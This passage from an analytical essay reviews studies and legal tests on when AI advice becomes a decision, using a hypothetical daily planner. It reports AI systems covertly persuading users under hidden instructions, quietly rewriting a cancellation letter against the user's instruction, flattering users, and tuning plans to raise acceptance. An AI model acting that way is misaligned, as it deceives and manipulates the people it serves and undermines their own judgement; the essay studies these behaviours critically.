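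The trial also varied how the chatbot gave advice. Half of the advice groups talked to a version that had their demographic details and their answers to questionnaires, including one about the problem. This information raised the follow rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Instructing the chatbot to give more concrete advice, or to take more care over safety, made no detectable difference.

The effect of personalisation doesn't clearly support or undermine the proposal to draw the boundary by how a tool selects its outputs. A chatbot that knows someone works nights can suggest things she is able to do, and she has good reason to follow those more often. Unlike the tuned plan, the chatbot studied hadn't learnt which wording made each person comply. In a later exploratory analysis, conversations with more flattery had higher follow rates, which is a closer parallel to the tuned plan's line of congratulations.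 But the researchers didn't control how much flattery anyone received, and an overall score for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, had no clear relation to following.

They also asked whether people were more careful when more was at stake. A language model graded the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Follow rates didn't differ detectably between low and high stakes, and stayed above 60 per cent at the highest stakes. Even among people who rated their own problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice, though that was the lowest rate for any level of severity.

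Luettgau and colleagues infer that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. The data don't quite support this if reliance means acting without checking. The trial recorded whether people acted on advice, but someone who left her job on the chatbot's advice may have thought about it for a fortnight first. The advice was also nearly always acceptable. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. If advice on serious matters is as sound as advice on trivial ones, following both equally often isn't a mistake. A better test would include some bad advice and measure whether people catch more of it when the stakes are high, but this would be hard to do ethically.

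Participants in the trial reported following much of the advice, but doing so had little measurable effect on their well-being, good or bad. Right after the conversation, those who had talked about a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

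These findings all rely on participants' own reports. Participants knew the researchers were interested in the advice, and some may have claimed to follow it because that seemed the right answer. Others may have forgotten what the chatbot said, or counted one walk around the park as following a plan to exercise daily. A booking agent's records would show what happened more reliably, but they would also show a completed day if Ines had slept through the deadline.

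### What counts as disempowerment

Records of conversations don't depend on people's memories, but they have other problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. Language models read the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries of many similar conversations instead of individual users' messages.

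They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature. Or only her action might go wrong, if she understands the facts and cares about the forest but, because she is short of time, submits a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her position.

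By this definition, deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. Sharma and colleagues point out that children appropriately defer to their parents and that some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They treat the loss of a skill similarly. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered, in their view, unless she needed that skill to see her situation accurately or act on what she cares about.

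The definition therefore sorts cases differently from the deference test. Pavel takes direction from his planner, but he isn't disempowered if his days suit his values. The tuned plan might disempower Ines, even though she reads every line, if the praise for full days has shifted her judgement of what a good day is. The definition also covers some cases that involve no direction, such as an honest mistake in a train timetable that gives its reader a false belief.

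Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. For actions, their scale depends on how much the user hands over. The examples in the last column apply this scale to Ines.

| Level | What the scale describes | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps clarify goals, or assists only with low-stakes or technical tasks | Ines asks whether five hours of work will fit before Thursday |
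| Mild | The user asks for input, sometimes for direction on minor matters, but keeps authority | She asks whether to answer the neighbour now |
| Moderate | The user regularly delegates some significant, isolated decisions or actions | She keeps asking which clients to accept, and accepts those |
| Severe | The user outsources many decisions and actions across different parts of life | Software decides her work, her health appointments and whom she sees |

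A daily planner is hard to place on this scale. The booking agent deals with Ines's health, her exercise and her neighbour in a single morning, which suggests a rating of "severe", but each decision is small enough to suggest "none". The scale could also give the same rating to a policy Pavel has thought through and a habit someone has drifted into.

### How often people hand decisions over

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted actions, in which someone seemed to hand over much of her life, appeared in about one conversation in 6,000, compared with one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. Moderate potential for distorted actions, in which someone regularly handed over particular decisions, was roughly fifty times as common as severe, at about one in 113. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the ordinary case is closer to Ines asking about the dentist than to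 a user who has stopped running her own affairs.

Rates also varied widely by subject. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5). The rate was roughly 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the conversations. This variation matters for a planner because a planner combines subjects that chatbot users usually raise separately. If most of the bookings Ines's agent made were for dentists and pools, its overall rate would be low and would show little about how it handles her friendships.

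There is also some evidence on the fourth proposed boundary, what a user could still do without her tool. About one conversation in 2,500 had signs of severe dependence, such as people saying they couldn't function without the assistant. The summaries describe users who asked whether to shower or eat first. A transcript can't show whether these people could plan a day before they had an assistant, so it isn't evidence that the assistant made them less able to. Some were in acute distress and might have struggled just as much without it.

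### Messages that users regretted

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm from users' actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations. In one group of about fifty cases, the assistant had written or coached a message to a romantic interest, former partner or relative, and the user had sent it and come back upset. The researchers' summary gives "it wasn't me" as an example of what users said, though the phrases in these summaries are illustrations, not exact quotations.

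These users saw every word before sending it. They had also asked for the script, often message by message, and people in such conversations mostly accepted what they got. Any account in which direction comes from the software's hidden aims will miss these cases. The deference test covers them better, because a person who asks what to say and sends the answer unchanged has accepted someone else's judgment about what to do.

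Regret alone doesn't prove that the message misrepresented the sender. Someone who writes an angry letter unaided may also say it wasn't like her after her former partner blocks her. Some of the regret may be about how the other person replied, and the study didn't compare these messages with ones users wrote themselves.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants that helps separate what people wanted from what they sent. In one condition, participants told the assistant to write a letter cancelling an arrangement, and it wrote one suspending the arrangement instead. Three-quarters sent the substitute. Eleven of those who did said at the end that they still wanted to cancel, so the letter carried out a decision they hadn't made. For the others, the letter may have changed what they wanted. A record of sent letters would look the same in both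 cases.

When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. Open resistance is more annoying, but it makes the disagreement easier for the user to notice. A booking agent that thinks Ines should see the neighbour less would do less damage by refusing to answer him than by quietly sending a less friendly reply than she asked for.

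### Ratings and what they reward

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the advice in a way that didn't fit their values. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

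Software tuned to users' immediate approval may learn to give confident verdicts and finished scripts, because regret comes later and often goes unrecorded. Ines, for example, accepts her tuned plan at seven in the morning and doesn't find out until evening whether the day went well. However, the ratings come from people who chose to leave one, and they don't show how the same user would have rated a different answer.

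Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers by how well people are likely to rate them and that developers often use to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answer that the model scored highest from increasingly large sets. As the sets grew, disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common among those picked. The model was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it did better than raw approval would suggest. So tuning an assistant to approval doesn't have to make it take over more decisions, but on this evidence it doesn't prevent that either.

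### What a single transcript leaves out

The researchers' estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. They would usually miss someone who sent a message on Monday and regretted it on Friday, or someone whose values had changed so gradually that she had nothing to complain about.

The estimates of potential could also be too high. A user may ask "what should I do?" twenty times, then close the window and do what her sister suggests. From the transcript, she would seem to have handed over the decision. Ines and Pavel would be hard to tell apart here too, because a transcript doesn't show whether a user weighs the advice in her head.

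The grading adds some uncertainty. More than 95 per cent of the language model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise. The rates are more useful for comparing subjects, provided the grader makes similar errors in each.

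Disempowerment potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have come to trust the assistant more, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same person across many conversations, and ideally ask her about them, to learn whether her reliance grows.

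### What people say they would hand over

Researchers can ask people about their preferences directly in surveys, though only about imagined tools. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, who were more willing to delegate tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health and professional work. Respondents wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less when they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no separate difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

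The worry about fulfilment suggests that people want to keep some decisions for reasons other than accuracy, as Raz's independence condition allows. The result for communication seems inconsistent with the regretted messages, probably because the category is too broad. A person could reasonably delegate a message telling a landlord about a leak but not one telling a brother that he has behaved badly. The survey can't settle this, because its 45 tasks got fewer than 60 answers each on average.

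A small laboratory study suggests that people give an agent wide freedom to plan but not to send messages for them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The tasks included planning two days around assignments, a work shift and a club meeting, and writing and sending an email to a professor. On a five-point scale, trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and the wish to approve the action first reached 4.65. A task with higher stakes, checking which file to submit for a grade, didn't produce the same reaction, apparently because the students could verify the result.

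The students were often dissatisfied when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the output as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". It supports the idea that carrying out a decision can be objectionable even when the decision is good. The study can't show how common the reaction is, because it had so few participants and used invented documents and a test email account. It does suggest that users would treat some of the booking agent's tasks differently from others. People like these students would probably let it arrange Ines's hours but would want to see the message declining the neighbour's coffee before it is sent, because he will read it and she can't take it back.

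### Whether models hand decisions back

An assistant can also leave a decision with the user by declining to make it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models respond when a user asks them to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. Each model answered 500 such requests, and another model scored the answers out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

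The average score was 39.2 per cent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Two models from the same company could differ by more than the company averages did. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current products behave, but the wide range suggests that developers can influence this behaviour considerably.

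It is debatable whether a recommendation given after some hesitation takes the decision away from anyone. The user is still free to refuse it, and friends give recommendations all the time. These requests differ because the user announces that she will follow the answer, whatever it is. She has let it replace her own judgment before seeing it, so the test concerns how users treat advice as much as what the model does. If the model only lists considerations, that may help her resume weighing them, or she may ask another model or toss a coin.

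The benchmark also tests whose goals an assistant serves. The simulated user has an eccentric value, such as a strong fondness for palindromes, and faces a choice between it and something conventional like money. A model scores well if it accepts her value and helps her act on it. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, averaging 25.1 per cent, although they did best at leaving important decisions to the user. An assistant can apparently leave a decision to the user and still nudge her towards what most people would want. For Ines, a planner could say "it's up to you" about coffee and still treat an hour with a neighbour as lost.

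Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores as a ranking or a target. Each simulated user sends only one message, so the tests can't measure what happens when a real person comes back the next day and asks again.

### Covert and open persuasion

The tuned plan seems worse than the single plan because its purpose is hidden, and people often assume that hidden influence is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that assumption in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version,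 and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would shift a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign would shift it by one, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

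One reason was lack of opportunity. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this was only part of the explanation, because even among people who did encounter the covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one.

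The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between hidden and open influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when the arguments were fresh. When the opening for the covert argument came in the last day before the survey, the estimated effect on the people the argument reached was 0.14. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media and gave some of them a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. Those participants' opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. So covert persuasion can work moderately well when the user is already talking about the relevant subject.

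That qualification matters for the tuned plan, which is about Ines's day every morning and so always has an opportunity to influence her. The plan also learns from her responses, whereas the chatbot followed a fixed instruction and didn't adjust to what worked on each person. And it affects what she notices first rather than her opinion about a policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a plan tuned to what she accepts would have a weak influence, but it does give a reason not to infer that a tool has a strong influence from the fact that someone designed it to influence people secretly.

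The large effect of the open conversation raises a problem for measuring direction by how far a person moves. Participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it relied largely on argument. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may have weighed it carefully, so a large shift can be compatible with governing herself. If she starts with the swim because it is at the top of the screen, she has moved very little, but she could not give a reason for it.

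People exposed to the covert campaign were also a little more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Their trust in it and the amount they used it didn't measurably change. These reactions give a company some commercial reason for restraint, but only if users can switch to something else. Ines might put up with a slightly pushy planner for years if it holds all her appointments.

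Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and watching for politicised answers, since the persuasion has to appear in what it writes. This would be harder with the tuned plan, which influences Ines through its layout, because software that adapts to its users should show them different layouts anyway.

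## How the law separates advice from decision

Judges and regulators can rarely run an experiment to measure how much a recommendation influenced someone. They still have to determine who made the decision, because a refused loan applicant needs to know whom to challenge, and a software company needs to know which rules apply to its product. Lawyers have therefore developed their own tests for distinguishing advice from decisions. Nobody designed these tests for daily planners, but they can be applied to Ines's phone, and they give different answers.

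### A score that lenders follow

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, but doesn't lend money itself. After a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

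Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Anyone facing such a decision can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, where it had to decide whether a credit score could be a decision when somebody else granted or refused the loan.

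The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a low one leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

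The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring logic to OQ. The bank might have that duty but couldn't fulfil it, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The finding about refusals is a follow rate that covers only low scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with scores below its threshold, and refuses 196 of those 200. It also refuses 240 of the other 800 because of the applicants' income or debts. A low score then almost always leads to refusal, but the bank still has to decide about applicants with higher scores. Like other follow rates, this one doesn't measure how many of the 196 the bank would have refused anyway. The court didn't need that number,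 because all 196 have the same interest in learning why they got a low score.

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but notes that whether a score is a decision now seems to depend on what its buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but only information if the bank weighs it with other evidence. Yet an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and points to an American law that makes agencies disclose scores, and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are used later.

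That would make the duty to explain much easier to apply. But it is a less convincing account of what a decision is, since it would count a score as a decision even if the lender ignored it. The court's version at least connects the label to what happens to the applicant.

### A reviewer who can change the result

The California Privacy Protection Agency considered a similar approach and dropped it. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. According to SHRM's *What Is ADMT*, "substantially facilitates" meant that the output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. This definition would probably have covered OQ's score.

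The final rules are narrower. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, they apply to technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
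2. She reviews and analyses the output together with other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on riskier uses for now, simplify compliance and move closer to the rules of other jurisdictions. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, called the package "gutted" in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, but conceded that Californians would still have more protection than people in most states.

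The rules on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions, meaning those about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses the technology for these decisions, explain the technology's logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed that date in November and noted that a Colorado law with very different thresholds takes effect on the same day.

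Suppose a clerk at a Californian lender receives a score for every applicant. If she understands the score, compares it with payslips and has the authority to approve a loan despite it, the rules don't treat the software as replacing her, even if she refuses nearly everyone with a low score. The follow rate, which decided OQ's case, wouldn't decide this one. If she confirms each result without looking at anything else, her employer is still using automated decision-making.

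The second condition is hard to enforce. A clerk with 300 files to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and the three conditions set no minimum time or minimum rate of disagreement. An inspector could read the employer's instructions and check that the software accepts a change, but would find it much harder to establish whether the clerk was thinking. Her follow rate might then become relevant again as evidence, since a reviewer who agrees with 10,000 scores in a row would need to explain why.

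The regulator also deleted the words "execute a decision" because it considered them already covered by "replace human decisionmaking". That seems wrong in general, since the booking agent can execute a plan that Ines wrote herself. But the two phrases may overlap enough for a bank's purposes.

### A recommendation the doctor can check

American law on medical software gives more weight to what the product makes possible than to what the human does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. Among other conditions, an exempt program must support or provide recommendations and let the professional independently review their basis, so that its makers don't intend her to "rely primarily" on them.

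For such a review, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, recommends that developers explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data it draws on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also include what is known and unknown about the particular patient. In one example, a program that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure also shows the doctor which criteria in the medical guidelines the patient meets and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

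The doctor also needs enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA doesn't accept that she can do this independently when she has to act urgently, because people in a hurry rely too much on automated suggestions. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may escape regulation, while one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours will not. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency supports this concern with a single article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. One article is weak support, but the FDA's reasoning doesn't depend on it, because a doctor with thirty seconds to act can't read a validation study, however good her judgement is.

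The January 2026 guidance drew attention mostly for its treatment of programs that recommend a single option. In 2022 the FDA had said that a program was a device if it offered one specific answer instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics complained that this forced developers to add artificial choices even where medical guidelines pointed to one best course. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

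Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) correctly describes this change as a reversible decision by the FDA not to regulate programs that still fail the test. Cooley instead wrote that a program with a single recommendation can now fall outside the device category. But when FDA staff presented the policy in March, they said in their slides, Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the antibiotic program meets every criterion except the one about supporting or providing recommendations. So in the agency's view, a single specific output still isn't support for a decision. The agency has only stopped objecting in some cases, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that it hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

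The number of options a program offers is a poor measure of how much of the decision it leaves to its user. A doctor who is shown one antibiotic and the reasons for it can compare those reasons with what she knows about the patient, but if she is shown five ranked drugs without reasons, she may just take the top one. A list does help when it includes alternatives she wouldn't have thought of, but developers can satisfy the requirement for several options by adding ones nobody would choose. The condition about independent review is better because it concerns the information she would need to disagree.

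Even that condition applies only to the program's design. If the doctor stops opening the explanations after a month, the program remains exempt, because the exemption depends on the use its makers intend.

### A board accustomed to act

Company directors owe legal duties, and courts can ban them from running companies. Someone who wants a director's power without the duties might stay off the board and tell its members what to do. British law calls such a person a shadow director, defined in section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* as someone on whose "directions or instructions" the directors are "accustomed to act".

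The Court of Appeal held in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), a disqualification case against two men, Deverell and Hopkins, that a board needn't be subservient for someone to be its shadow director. The trial judge had thought that the board had to do what the shadow director told it and exercise "no or at least no substantial independent judgement", as Vistra's *The Deverell case* quotes him. Lord Justice Morritt held that surrendering its discretion would be enough to show that a board was following directions, but that this wasn't necessary. Directors could think before acting and still be following directions. If they usually took someone's advice, it was irrelevant that they used their own discretion when he gave none.

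Morritt also held that advice can count as direction, since advice, direction and instruction all give guidance. A court decides objectively which communications qualify, and in many cases it is enough to prove the communication and its consequence. Nobody has to prove what either side understood or expected, and calling something a suggestion doesn't settle the matter. Morritt said the law's purpose is to identify people with real influence over a company's affairs, so the test resembles the economists' distinction between formal and real control.

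Suppose a company's retired founder sends the board a proposal every month, and the directors discuss each one for an hour and adopt 19 out of 20. The trial judge in *Deverell* would probably have cleared the founder because the discussions showed enough independent judgement. After the appeal in that case, such discussions are no defence. It also doesn't matter whether the founder hides the influence, since Lord Justice Robert Walker had already said in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999) that it may be concealed, open or a mixture.

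The founder becomes a shadow director only once the board is accustomed to following the founder's proposals. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors* (2005), the court held that deals made before the habit had formed didn't become invalid once it had. The shadow director test is the only one of the four that requires a habit.

This test is broad enough to turn many trusted advisers into shadow directors, so the *Companies Act 2006* provides that nobody is one "by reason only" that the board acts on advice given in a professional capacity. The exception protects a solicitor whose legal advice the board has followed for twenty years, but it doesn't cover choosing the company's suppliers if she starts doing that too.

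The solicitor and the founder may affect the board in the same way. The directors may even think less about her letters than about the founder's proposals, because they can't judge the law for themselves. The exception therefore depends on the adviser's role, not on how the directors reason or how often they agree. This is presumably because companies need legal advice, and a solicitor who gave it would otherwise take on a director's duties. Parliament thus accepted that how regularly a board follows someone's advice or proposals can't by itself separate an adviser from a director.

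### Four verdicts on two plans

The tests apply to planners only by analogy. A planner isn't a person, so it can't be a shadow director, and rearranging a day's tasks doesn't require the FDA's permission. Suppose Ines weighs the single plan every morning and carries it out on 80 mornings out of 100, while Pavel starts on the first line without weighing the plan and carries it out on 98. When Ines switches to the tuned plan, she still reads every line, but its presentation raises her rate to 95 mornings out of 100.

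| Test | Ines, single plan | Pavel, single plan | Ines, tuned plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OQ v Land Hessen* | Probably advice | Decision | Decision |
| California's rules | Advice | Decision | Probably advice |
| FDA guidance | Not mere support | Not mere support | Not mere support |
| Shadow directors | Direction | Direction | Direction |

The CJEU's reasoning depends on how regularly the recommendation determines the outcome. If Ines accepts the planner's schedule on 80 mornings out of 100, that is hardly "almost all cases", but 95 may be. So the same schedule changes from advice into a decision when tuning makes her accept it more often. This result is reasonable, although a better schedule could have raised her acceptance rate just as much. Genicot's objection is weaker here because the planner's developers have a record of every time she pressed "accept", whereas a credit agency may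 not know what a bank does with a score.

Only California's conditions separate Ines from Pavel by how they think. Pavel has the authority to change the plan and presumably understands it, but he doesn't analyse it alongside anything else. The condition he fails is close to a test of whether he treats the plan as a pre-emptive reason. The tuned plan is harder to classify. Ines analyses it and can change it, even though "edit" is inside a menu, but it is less clear whether she knows how to interpret it. The software put the swim at the top because she accepts more plans that way. If she thinks its position shows its importance, she is misreading part of the output. A regulator might say that she understands a timetable, and would then miss the feature that makes the tuned plan troubling.

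Under the FDA's approach, it makes no difference that Ines is careful and Pavel is not. Both plans give one specific output, and the exception for a single appropriate option wouldn't help, because a Tuesday seldom has only one reasonable schedule. The ranked list would do better, because the agency accepts prioritised lists. This approach is too hard on the single plan. If the screen explained that translation is scheduled for one o'clock because five hours of work remain before Thursday, Ines could check the reason in seconds and would be better placed to disagree than with a list that gave no reasons.

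The independent review requirement, taken alone, covers the tuned plan better. The guidance recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, whereas the tuned plan puts first whatever makes people more likely to accept it. Developers who had to explain the basis of the recommendation could describe the deadlines truthfully and still leave out why the swim was at the top. To meet the purpose of the requirement, they would also have to explain why the plan was presented that way.

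Company law gives the widest answer. Ines usually follows the plan, and considering it first is no defence. The analogy still requires the plan to have some influence, and a court would find none if she would have planned the same day herself on all 80 mornings. Tuning doesn't affect this test, because concealed and open influence count equally. But on her first morning with either plan, she wouldn't yet be accustomed to following it, whereas the FDA's classification would be the same from the start.

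The exception for professional advice may suit some planners. Software that proposed only when to file tax papers would resemble an accountant who advises only on accounts, and always following it might be no more suspicious than always following her. A planner that also decides whether Ines sees her neighbour isn't limited to one professional field in this way. If professional advice is protected because the adviser gives it for the client's benefit, the tuned plan wouldn't deserve the exception even for taxes.

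### Other people's reliance and one's own

The disagreement arises partly because the labels have different legal consequences. If a court finds that someone is a shadow director, that person takes on duties, but the appointed directors keep theirs. A broad definition therefore does little harm to the board, and finding that someone directed it doesn't imply that its members had stopped thinking for themselves. The European and Californian labels give rights to people affected by a decision. The FDA's label determines whether the agency oversees a product before patients depend on it.

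These last three rules mainly protect someone from another person's reliance on a tool. OQ didn't choose SCHUFA's score, and a patient doesn't choose the program her doctor consults. In Ines's story, the nearest equivalent is the neighbour, who doesn't get his coffee because she relied on a planner. A cancelled coffee is not a legal or similarly significant effect, and it isn't on California's list of significant decisions, though he might reasonably want an explanation. When Ines relies on the planner for her own day, she both uses the output and lives with the result. She can stop using the planner, but OQ could not opt out of her score.

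European law partly recognises this difference. The CJEU explained that Article 22 allows automated decisions in some cases, including when the person explicitly consents. Even then, she keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Consent makes the decision lawful, but it is still automated. Similarly, Pavel's January resolution to follow the planner may make his reliance on it reasonable without making its schedule his own judgement about how to spend the day.

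American medical law, by contrast, treats software that recommends treatment to patients or their carers, rather than to professionals, as a device, so a good explanation can't earn it the exemption that the doctor's program gets. Under other policies, the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone. Congress limited the exemption to software for health professionals, plausibly because they have the training to check the basis for a recommendation. If an app tells Ines how to treat a toothache, she has no such training. She is more like the doctor when the advice is about her own Tuesday, because she knows things about the translation and the neighbour that the software lacks, and she can use them to judge its reasons if the developers let her see those reasons.
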